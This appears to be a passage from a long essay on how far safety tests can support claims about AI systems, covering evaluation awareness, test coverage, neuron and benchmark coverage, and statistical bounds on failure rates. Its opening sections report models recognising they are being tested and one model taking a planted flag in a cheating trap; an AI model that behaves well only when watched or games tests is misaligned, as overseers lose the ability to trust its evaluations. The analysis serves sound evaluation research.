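In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests that put its Claude Haiku 4.5 model in extreme situations where it might commit blackmail or attempt murder. The model showed "many clear examples of verbalized evaluation awareness" (system card, quoted in Willison 2025), meaning that it wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind.

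Models can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. To detect this, Anthropic's researchers analysed the internal activity of a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural suite that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

Later system cards report that models' awareness of being tested remains a problem. In June 2026, Anthropic called the rates for Claude Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed this awareness in writing significantly more than earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter Transformer.

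To test whether Sol and Astra would cheat, OpenAI took some difficult problems from ExploitGym, a test set where a model proves success by finding a hidden string, or flag. It then planted a second flag in the test's own software. Sol went for the planted flag in most runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded, so it may have recognised the trap.

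That is a serious rival explanation, but the figures do not establish it. Astra also left the bait alone in the runs where it wrote nothing about grading, although it may have had suspicions it didn't write down. Reasoning about grading also differs from recognising a safety test, since a model could expect someone to grade a hard technical problem without suspecting that the second flag was bait. OpenAI has reported that, late in one model's training, its researchers found so much elaborate reasoning of this kind that they struggled to answer the question "does the model think it's in an alignment evaluation?"

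The 29 per cent and 50 per cent figures should not be compared, because one is a share of transcripts from a broad suite, based on internal signals, and the other is a share of runs of a single test, based on written reasoning. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that claims about test awareness should be reported with their conditions, denominators and scoring methods.

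How much such a rate matters depends on what the model does when it recognises a test. In the worst case, it always behaves well then. If it recognises a random share r of tests and fails a share f of all tests, its failure rate when it suspects nothing is

f / (1 − r)

When r is 29 per cent, the true failure rate is 1.4 times the measured one. It is double at 50 per cent and 20 times as high at 95 per cent. If there were no failures, 100 passes would count as only 71 when r is 29 per cent.

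Models probably recognise some kinds of test more often than others. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the clear cases of Mythos Preview recognising a test in writing came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from ones designed to look like tests. Developers most need evidence from extreme scenarios, but the passes that should be discounted may be concentrated there. If so, a low overall rate of recognition would do little to show that the passes in those scenarios are reliable evidence.

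A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to vary the model's suspicion while keeping the scenario the same, which is Borsboom and colleagues' causal condition again. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes Anthropic doing this by suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion. If the model still behaves well, recognition is a less likely explanation for its good behaviour. A change in behaviour would be harder to interpret, because the suppression could also disturb other things in the model.

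More realistic tests can also reduce the problem. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays privacy-protected versions of earlier user conversations with a new model before its release. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that this made models less likely to recognise a test and improved OpenAI's estimates of the risks after launch. The improved estimates are predictive evidence, which safety tests seldom have. The method probably works best for everyday behaviour, because past conversations will contain few situations as extreme as those in which Anthropic saw Haiku recognise tests.

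Realistic tests and internal measurements can therefore preserve some of the evidence and help a tester identify which passes to discount. The remaining passes still support only a modest claim. In September, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stating that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Some controls avoid the difficulty. A database filter that keeps customers apart works the same way whatever the model suspects. But if the invented service relies instead on an instruction telling the model not to reveal other customers' data, the model's suspicions could affect every isolation case. Two operators who implement the same control in these different ways could both record 40 passes and have evidence of quite different strength.

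### Testing the rival explanations

For a single test case, a tester can start by defining the property. For isolation, "another customer's data" might mean any fact that the service could have learned only from that customer's records, including paraphrases and sums as well as exact copies. The operator also has to decide whether an average across all customers counts, since with only two customers, each could work out the other's figure from the average.

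Next, the tester lists reasons why the invoice case might pass even though isolation is weak, and designs a check for each:

| Rival explanation of the pass | Check |
|---|---|
| The reply gave away B's data in another form | Plant several distinctive facts in B's records, search for each, and have a person read a sample of the stored replies |
| The model recognised an artificial test | Rebuild the case with ordinary-looking records and a realistic conversation, and compare the results |
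| The model declined to look up the invoice, and nothing else would have stopped it | In a test copy, replace the model with a script that requests B's invoice from within A's session |

The third check is probably the most informative because it removes the model's choices from the test. If the script gets the invoice, the 40 passes depended on those choices, and a customer who found the right wording might get the invoice too.

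## When do many tests add up to coverage?

In each of the 40 remaining isolation cases in the invented service, customer A asks directly about customer B's records. The cases come from five templates, one each for B's latest invoice, orders, delivery address, support tickets and contract. Within a template, the cases differ only in the customers' names and the wording.

Coverage is the share of a stated set of items that the tests touch, so it depends on what someone chose to count. Suppose the program that looks up customer records has 300 lines, and the 40 cases run 270 of them. The operator also lists eight kinds of data that could leak: the five kinds of record, plus uploaded files, search results and saved conversations. A more detailed list might combine these eight with three ways of asking (a direct question, a follow-up in a long conversation, or an instruction hidden in a document),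 five languages, three ways of connecting and two levels of traffic. That makes 8 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 720 situations. All 40 cases are direct questions in English, sent through the website when traffic is low.

| What the operator counts | Touched by the 40 cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements (the isolation control) | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Lines of code in the look-up program | 270 of 300 | 90% |
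| Risk categories (kinds of data that could leak) | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Situations | 5 of 720 | 0.7% |

All four figures are correct. The first would be the same if the operator had only one isolation case. The last is closest to what a customer would want to know but the hardest to define, because someone has to decide which differences between situations matter. An operator who left languages off the list would count 144 situations and get a coverage of 3.5 per cent.

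### Code coverage and fault detection

Programmers usually measure coverage by counting the lines of code that tests run, or the branches, which are the alternative paths a program can take. Tests can run code without checking it, as Hill's did, so *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) focuses on which behaviours would make a test fail if those behaviours were wrong.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied how well coverage predicts the number of faults a test suite will find. They built suites from random subsets of the existing tests for five large Java programs, drawing 1,000 subsets at each of several sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, for 31,000 suites in total. Then they put small faults into the programs, as in mutation testing, and counted how many each suite detected.

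Test suites with higher coverage found more faults when suite size was ignored. The rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that coverage and faults found put the suites in the same order. But a larger suite tends to have both higher coverage and more chances to find a fault. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For Joda Time, which handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted faults found little better than a simple count of the lines run.

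Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, but high coverage is a poor target and does not show that a suite is effective. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) presents much the same view.

Holmes later co-wrote a reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argued that researchers should not hold size fixed in this way. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or catch a bug, not to reach a set number, so a random sample of 300 tests doesn't resemble a suite that anyone would build. Coverage and size also rise together so closely that fixing size removes much of the variation in coverage, which weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection even if coverage matters. If size completely determined coverage,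 all suites of one size would have the same coverage, and no correlation could be calculated.

They also point out that the highest possible correlation can be well below 1. When the outcome is whether a suite detected one particular fault, and 90 per cent of suites detect it, the maximum is about 0.58. This objection is more serious for a later study of single faults than for the 2014 paper, which scored each suite on thousands of faults.

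For each of 231 real faults, Chen and colleagues picked tests at random, kept only those that raised coverage, and compared the resulting suite with the same number of tests picked at random. On average, the suites chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. Once coverage was complete, it could no longer be used to choose tests, and the best approach was to switch to mutation testing.

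Both papers can be right because they address different questions. Coverage helps a tester decide which test to add next, but it is a poor way for an outsider to grade a finished suite. Some of the best evidence for the second point comes from the reply. When the researchers reduced suites that had detected a fault to smaller ones with the same coverage, many of the smaller suites no longer detected it. Developers had written these tests, presumably to check something, and tests written only to raise coverage might do worse.

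### Coverage as a search for missing requirements

*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes how aviation engineers use code coverage under DO-178C, a standard for airborne software. Engineers first write tests from the requirements alone and check that these tests cover the requirements adequately. Then they run the tests to see which code is left unexercised.

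A gap at the second step needs an explanation. According to *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015), the testers may have forgotten to test a case in the requirements, a requirement may be too vague, or the code may be unreachable. The code may also do something that no requirement mentions.

Suppose the operator of the invented service examines the 30 lines that its isolation cases never ran. Twenty of them return a record to its owner, and they never ran because every case requests someone else's record. The other ten let the operator's support staff open any customer's records, which no requirement mentions. Those ten lines bypass the isolation control, and the operator found them by checking which lines the tests had missed. If a manager had demanded 100 per cent coverage, a developer might have written a quick test that opens a record in support mode and checks nothing. That test would have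 raised the coverage figure without anyone asking why support mode existed.

For the most critical software, the standard requires MC/DC. By the definition in *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024), each condition in a decision needs two tests that differ only in that condition and lead to different outcomes. Suppose the invented service shows a record only if the requester owns it and nobody has archived it. Three tests are enough:

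| Requester owns the record | Record is not archived | Service shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

Comparing the first two tests shows that ownership matters, and comparing the first and third shows that archiving matters. If all 40 isolation cases ask for current records, they cover only the second test.

Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the aviation requirement may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because it measured whether coverage predicts how many faults a suite will find. Coverage is measured under DO-178C in large part because gaps can reveal missing requirements, and the experiment didn't measure how often they do.

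### Counting neurons

Code coverage reveals little about a language model, because nearly every prompt runs the same lines of code. Researchers have therefore tried to measure which of a model's neurons a set of prompts activates. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such measures can be used to identify a good set of safety tests.

They started with harmful requests from two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench, and added different kinds of prompt. A good measure should rise when they add successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and hardly move when they add harmless requests or rephrased copies. These are the average changes for three open models, first for five existing neuron measures and then for RACC, their own set of measures:

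| Prompts added | Neurons, SorryBench | Neurons, ORBench | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +8.8% | +7.9% | +5.8% | +11.0% |
| Rephrased copies | +7.8% | +21.7% | +1.7% | +6.7% |
| Harmless requests | +21.6% | +43.3% | +0.8% | +2.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.6% | +12.9% | +7.7% | +17.9% |

Harmless requests raised neuron coverage more than successful jailbreaks did, so a tester could increase the figure by adding harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes. The simplest neuron measure, the share of neurons that at least one prompt activates strongly, was also no use because it started at about 99 per cent or more and could barely rise.

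RACC uses a narrower denominator. It gives the model 100 harmful prompts and finds the 64 directions in the model's internal activity along which those prompts differ most. It then measures how widely a test suite activates these directions, separately and in combination. RACC ranks the four additions much more sensibly, but on ORBench, adding rephrased copies still raised the coverage score about 60 per cent as much as adding new harmful requests did.

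RACC also depends on the 100 prompts chosen at the start. Wei and colleagues found that suites scored about 25 per cent lower on average when none of their harm categories appeared in those prompts than when their categories matched. They intended this, since the measure is meant to reflect the chosen risks. But a tester who discovered a new kind of harm might get little credit for it.

### Counting risk categories

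Counting categories of risk is more common. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which turns duties under the AI Act into concrete commitments, lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies) for developers of the most powerful models to evaluate. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in six benchmarks relate to each one.

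The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, so the researchers used an AI model to label them. First, experts and three models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for the full set because it agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

It found no questions on three capabilities: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. It found five on autonomy and 17 on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. More than 100,000 were counted under the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact. The kappa figures don't help much in judging the three zeros, because the sample probably contained few or no questions on those capabilities. But the zeros are plausible, since these benchmarks mostly test knowledge,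 common sense, reasoning and social bias.

The paper reports 88.2 per cent coverage for harmful manipulation and 0.4 per cent for loss of control. These figures are percentages of all the questions, so they show where the questions are concentrated, not how much of either risk they test. Most of the 88.2 per cent are questions on hallucination and bias, which the researchers judged relevant to manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, concern a model's ability to manipulate people. Similarly, 9,502 questions appear to test whether a model can handle images or sound, but Prandi and colleagues found that most only describe something visual in words.

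The three zeros apply to six public benchmarks in 2025. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, which may partly explain the zero for AI research, and they acknowledged that companies also commission confidential tests. Public evidence has grown since then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most leading developers now test new models for various capabilities relevant to loss of control. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard that scores 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks and covers four risks from the Code of Practice, including loss of control.

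Bench-2-CoP is therefore not proof that nobody tests for loss of control. It is less clear whether public tests now cover all three missing capabilities, because the dashboard reports results by risk and benchmark, not by capability. Emmerson and colleagues also say coverage is still uneven across the risks.

### Searching for what a benchmark missed

A benchmark can touch every category on a list and still miss many ways of failing within each one. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, a different group from the one that replied to the 2014 study, tried to measure this for AI agents that use tools such as email and banking software. Their method, SafeAudit, has four steps:

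1. An AI model reads each test case in an existing benchmark and writes a specific rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour in it.
2. The researchers reduce these to a small set of rules that stops all the unsafe behaviour in the benchmark's own cases.
3. Another AI model works out how the same tools could lead to harm in other ways, and writes new test cases, usually 500.
4. The agent attempts the new cases with the rules in its instructions. The uncovered rate is the share in which it still acts unsafely.

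In one new case, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an invoice and use the payment link from that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from another one, which may be malicious. The benchmark's rules did not prevent this.

Across 12 tool sets from three benchmarks, the uncovered rate for three older models ranged from 5.6 to 78.0 per cent. GPT-5's rate ranged from 6.6 to 13.4 per cent on five tool sets from one of the benchmarks.

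These rates depend on the model being tested as well as the benchmark. With the same benchmark's email tools, the rate was 56.4 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9.8 per cent for GPT-5, probably because GPT-5 was better at applying its rules to unfamiliar cases. The rate also depends on who writes the new cases. When the researchers simply asked a model for unsafe situations, the rate for GPT-4o mini with the email tools was 31.8 per cent. Grading errors may partly explain the lowest rates, since the AI judge is correct about 91.5 per cent of the time.

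SafeAudit is still useful because each uncovered case is a concrete failure that a developer can examine. Chen and colleagues do not claim to measure absolute completeness, since the number of possible unsafe situations is unlimited. The uncovered rate rose as they added cases and then levelled off, but this may only mean that the model writing the cases had stopped producing new kinds of cases.

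### Coverage illusions

A coverage illusion is a high coverage figure that hides situations in which no test challenged the control. Near-duplicate tests are a common cause. The 40 isolation cases cover no more kinds of data than five would, and they are weaker evidence of a low failure rate than 40 independent cases would be. Emmerson and colleagues reduce this problem by filtering out items that are too similar.

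Rewording a test can still be useful. Emmerson and colleagues also gave each model several versions of every item, such as a paraphrase, a more casual wording and a realistic work scenario. When they counted only the worst result for each item, the models' safety scores were about 15 to 37 points lower than their averages. Taking the worst result can only lower a score, and a human rater judged that about one in six sampled versions no longer tested the same harm. Even so, gaps this large suggest that models often handle one version safely and fail another. Eight wordings of the invoice question are close to one test if the invented service separates customers' data with a database filter, but they are worth more if it relies on an instruction to the model.

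Easy cases can create the same illusion, because a test can involve an item without being likely to expose a failure. In Bench-2-CoP, 88,648 of the questions on hallucination come from MMLU, a set of exam questions where a wrong answer may show only that a model doesn't know a fact. Another 738 come from TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to tempt models into repeating popular falsehoods. A simple count gives the exam questions 120 times the weight. The isolation cases are probably easy too, since "show me customer B's invoice" is about the most obvious request a service could refuse.

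Coverage can look high even when some categories have only a handful of tests. If one question is enough for a category to count as covered, the six benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP cover 17 of 22 categories, or 77 per cent, even though only five of their nearly 195,000 questions are about autonomy. In the invented service, a single case about an uploaded file would raise the coverage of kinds of data from 63 to 75 per cent, but it would leave open what happens with large files, shared files or files that a customer has deleted. Reporting the number of distinct tests for each category would show which categories have only a few.

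Untested combinations are harder to spot because every item on the list can have plenty of tests. A service might keep uploaded files apart and handle long conversations safely, yet leak a file when a customer asks for it late in a long conversation. Testers often use combinatorial testing to address this, which *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* describes as dividing the inputs into groups and testing every combination of a chosen number of groups.

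The 720 invented situations contain 165 possible pairs of conditions, such as "uploaded file" with "busy service" or "hidden instruction" with "French". The operator's 40 cases cover 26 of these pairs, or 16 per cent. A different set of 40 cases, chosen so that each one adds new pairs, could cover all 165. That set would still include only 40 of the 720 situations, and it could miss a leak that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a request in French for an uploaded file while the service is busy.

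## How low a failure rate can a run of passes establish?

No set of tests covers every situation, but the operator can learn something about untested sessions by treating the test cases as a sample. If the cases resemble a random draw from real use, a run of passes puts an upper limit on how often the service is likely to leak.

Let p be the failure rate, meaning the probability that a session leaks. One session passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent sessions all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

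(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Solving for n instead gives the number of passes a tester needs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The safety standard IEC 61508 contains nearly the same figures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's table, which requires 3,000 failure-free uses to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, and 4,600 at 99 per cent.

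Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that software with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It is not the probability that this particular service's failure rate is below the bound. To calculate that, you need a starting probability, as with likelihood ratios.

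These are the bounds for the isolation control, depending on what counts as a test:

| What counts as a test | Passes | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every case with the isolation tag | 60 | 4.9% |
| Cases that could fail and bear on isolation | 40 | 7.2% |
| Templates | 5 | 45% |

If the service handles 10,000 sessions a day, a failure rate of 7.2 per cent would mean 720 leaks a day. The 40 passes can't rule out a rate that high, though nobody thinks the service is that bad. The control allows no leaks in any session, but the bound stays above zero however many tests pass, so an operator who wants to rely on sampling has to name a failure rate that it would accept.

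### Eight variants of one question

With eight variants to a template, the right bound lies somewhere between 7.2 and 45 per cent. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same template. If ρ is 0, a failure in one variant doesn't change the probability that another fails. If ρ is 1, all eight pass or fail together. In general, if one variant fails, the probability that another also fails is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. With a failure rate of 5 per cent and ρ of 0.5, that probability is about 53 per cent.

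Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives an effective number of independent tests, which goes into the formula for the bound:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective tests | Approximate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 23.5 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 29% |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 45% |

The two middle bounds are rough because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, while the chance of a run with no failures depends on more than the correlation between pairs. For example, if each template's eight variants had a 50 per cent chance of sharing one result and otherwise behaved independently, ρ would also be 0.5, but the exact bound would be 16 per cent, not 29.

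The operator also can't estimate ρ from these results, because all 40 cases passed and estimating a correlation requires some failures. It could switch off part of the control in a test copy, or look at earlier builds that failed some cases, to see whether variants of the same template fail together. Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to use the number of templates, rather than variants, as the sample size.

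### What the bound takes for granted

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent, that testers sampled them in proportion to how often they occur in use, that the system stays the same and that the oracle is correct.

The 40 cases clearly violate the assumption that test cases resemble real use. Real customers seldom ask directly for another customer's records, so at best the bound applies only to such direct requests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability always depends on its environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use reliability measured in one environment to calculate reliability in another.

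An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing sessions deliberately. The failure rate p is an average over sessions, weighted by how often each kind occurs, and an attacker doesn't follow those frequencies. Suppose the service leaks only in response to one strange phrase that turns up once in ten million ordinary sessions. Then 29,956 test sessions will almost certainly all pass, and the bound of 1 in 10,000 is true, but someone who finds the phrase can cause a leak every time. Daniels and Tudor mention a harmless real example, the flight simulator in Excel 97, which opens only after an exact series of keystrokes that random use would hardly ever produce.

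Testers should attack the service themselves, but a week of failed attacks doesn't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how future attackers will choose their inputs.

It is hard to assume that a system under active development hasn't changed. According to Daniels and Tudor, a reliability claim covers only the version that was tested, and any change resets the count of failure-free hours to zero unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. Fixing a fault is also a change. They contrast 10,000 hours without failure with 10,000 hours in which engineers found and fixed ten faults. Both end with no known faults, but they would expect more to appear in the second case.

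If the oracle misses some leaks, the bound applies only to the leaks it detects. If it detects half of all leaks at random, a bound of 7.2 per cent on detected leaks becomes a bound of about 14 per cent on all leaks.

### Asking a model more than once

A language model can refuse a prompt on one try and give a harmful answer to the same prompt on the next, because most models choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

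In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, each 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds. AI judges labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most common of a prompt's 20 labels as correct and checked how often a single reply matched it. Using one reply per prompt gave the wrong label for about 7.5 per cent of prompts. This error rate rose from 1.3 per cent at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, to 9.7 per cent at temperature 1. With the temperatures pooled, using three replies per prompt reduced the error rate to 4.9 per cent, and using ten reduced it to 2.2 per cent.

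Scoring a prompt by its most common label is sensible for comparing models but not for testing a control that forbids something, because a prompt with 17 refusals and 3 harmful answers counts as a refusal. Larsen also found that, for the median of the 454 combinations of model and prompt that had produced at least one full compliance, someone who kept asking could expect to succeed in about two tries.

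A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in 20 will pass a single test 95 per cent of the time, and ten tests in a row 60 per cent of the time. It takes 59 harmless replies in a row to bound the rate for that prompt at 5 per cent, but they are weak evidence about other prompts. If each of the operator's 40 isolation cases passed ten times out of ten, the operator would have 400 passes, but the 0.7 per cent bound for 400 independent tests would not apply, because repeats of a case are even less independent than variants of a template.

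Larsen tested small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may be steadier. Some of the apparent instability came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but for nine of those prompts the judge labelled the five replies inconsistently.

### Concluding that a capability is absent

The same arithmetic applies when evaluators want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, except that the model's successes, rather than its failures, count against the conclusion. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold success rate in advance, runs independent trials and concludes that the true rate is below the threshold only if the model succeeds few enough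 times.

They applied this to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied. An evaluation with 100 attempts, all of which fail, rules out only success rates above about 3 per cent. That may not be enough if an attacker can try a thousand times.

A good system can also fail the test if there are too few trials. A service that leaks in 1 session in 10,000, a tenth of the target rate of 1 in 1,000, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one leak in 2,995 tests. The operator could allow one failure, but would then need about 4,740 tests to establish the same bound.

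Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, which checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence for one conclusion is strong enough. Its error rates already account for the repeated checking. When the capability is absent, the test needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average.

Testing many capabilities raises the number of clean trials each one needs. With ten capabilities and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing each, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 50 per cent. A simple correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent by ten. Each capability then needs 5,296 clean trials instead of 2,995 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

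### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to base certification on such bounds. They object that no major framework for AI regulation sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Under their April 2026 proposal, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then samples the system's behaviour, and the system is certified only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's figure. After a material update, the system must be sampled again.

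Separating the two decisions is a good idea because it would stop a developer from running whatever tests it can afford and then declaring the resulting bound acceptable.

The measurement is less convincing. It starts with inputs that a neural network classifies correctly, such as photographs of pedestrians, and changes each one slightly at random many times. For each altered version, it records the network's confidence in the best-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the curve gives the probability that the network will choose a wrong answer. The method then averages over inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. The result doesn't cover deliberate attacks, or the network's mistakes on unaltered inputs, since the method starts only with inputs it classifies correctly. Levy and Perl also report that the scores often don't fit a bell curve when the system is a language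 model and the changes are typing errors.

Their worked example, an automatic braking system, has a target of one failure in a billion hours but no measured result. They say developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample required for a given margin. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, the sample is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs.

### What testing alone cannot reach

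Butler and Finelli worked through this problem at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a typical aircraft-control requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

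Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement takes about 16 days. They doubted that this would help much, since systems that act rarely usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to check whether each answer is right.

The invented service is closer to this exception than an aircraft is. At ten seconds per session, with 100 automated sessions running at a time, 29,956 tests would take about 50 minutes. A person spending a minute on each reply would need about 500 hours to check them all. A bound of 1 in 10,000 is therefore practical if a program can check the replies, but the quality of that program is then very important.

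Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit in 1993 by a Bayesian route. Take an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is and sees it run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after a thousand hours without a failure, the odds of another thousand are even. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, this observer must first watch a billion. Someone who already had good reasons for confidence can reach even odds with a shorter test, but most of their final confidence then comes from those reasons, not from the test.

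### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, is meant to use such reasons without exaggerating them. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can honestly supply one. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as "75 per cent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Its result is the lowest final confidence that any set of starting probabilities fitting this statement would give.

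Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe the method. Call the developers' goal ε, the assessor's confidence that the system meets it θ, and the bound that the tests have to support b. After a clean run, the worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n independent passes, confidence in the bound is at least

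θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose an inspection of the invented service's code justifies 75 per cent confidence that it leaks in at most 1 session in 10,000, and a customer wants to know whether the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Forty independent passes raise confidence from 75 to only 76 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 2,050 passes.

Salako and Zhao then let the assessor doubt that the tests are independent, and find that more passes can lower confidence. In one case, the assessor sees a 5 per cent chance that the service misses the customer's bound and that all the tests pass or fail together, perhaps because the oracle can't detect a leak. By their method, guaranteed confidence peaks at about 90 per cent after some 3,600 passes and falls to 43 per cent by 30,000.

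The guaranteed figure falls because a service that leaks once in 10,000 sessions should have leaked about three times by then, so a perfect record starts to look like the result of a fault in the tests. If the assessor's 75 per cent were instead confidence that the service never leaks, the figure would level off at 94 per cent rather than fall. A positive control can remove the remaining doubt, which more passes can't do. Salako and Zhao note that a few failures during testing can also help, since they show that the results can differ.

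In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) develops the method further by deriving worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future.

The weak point of this approach is the starting confidence. Salako and Zhao, in their companion paper on independence, call eliciting it an open problem for Bayesian approaches in general. A developer's record gives only limited support. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if five earlier products all met their goals and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is 6/7, or 86 per cent. Expert analysis can also be wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong.

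Daniels and Tudor object to giving software a failure rate at all. Most statistical models assume that every run has the same chance of success, but programs store information and their surroundings change. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. They prefer to rely on mathematical proof that the code meets its specification and on aviation's development standards. They cite nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to those standards failed to implement its requirements.

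Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, answer that the leap-year tester made a textbook mistake by not sampling all the dates on which the program would run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argues that the examples violate the model's conditions. Littlewood and Strigini agree that testing can't confirm ultra-high reliability in advance, but they point to the main software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that this system met its requirement of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands. They add that 30 years without a crash is itself an informal statistical argument.

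For modest targets, Littlewood and Strigini have the better argument, at least where the conditions hold. A reactor protection system meets them well because demands on it are rare and largely unrelated. An AI service that keeps memory from earlier sessions and changes its model every few weeks is more like Daniels and Tudor's examples. Its operator would have to count each whole session, including any memory the service starts with, as one test, and restart the count with each new model.

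## What would show that an isolation requirement holds?

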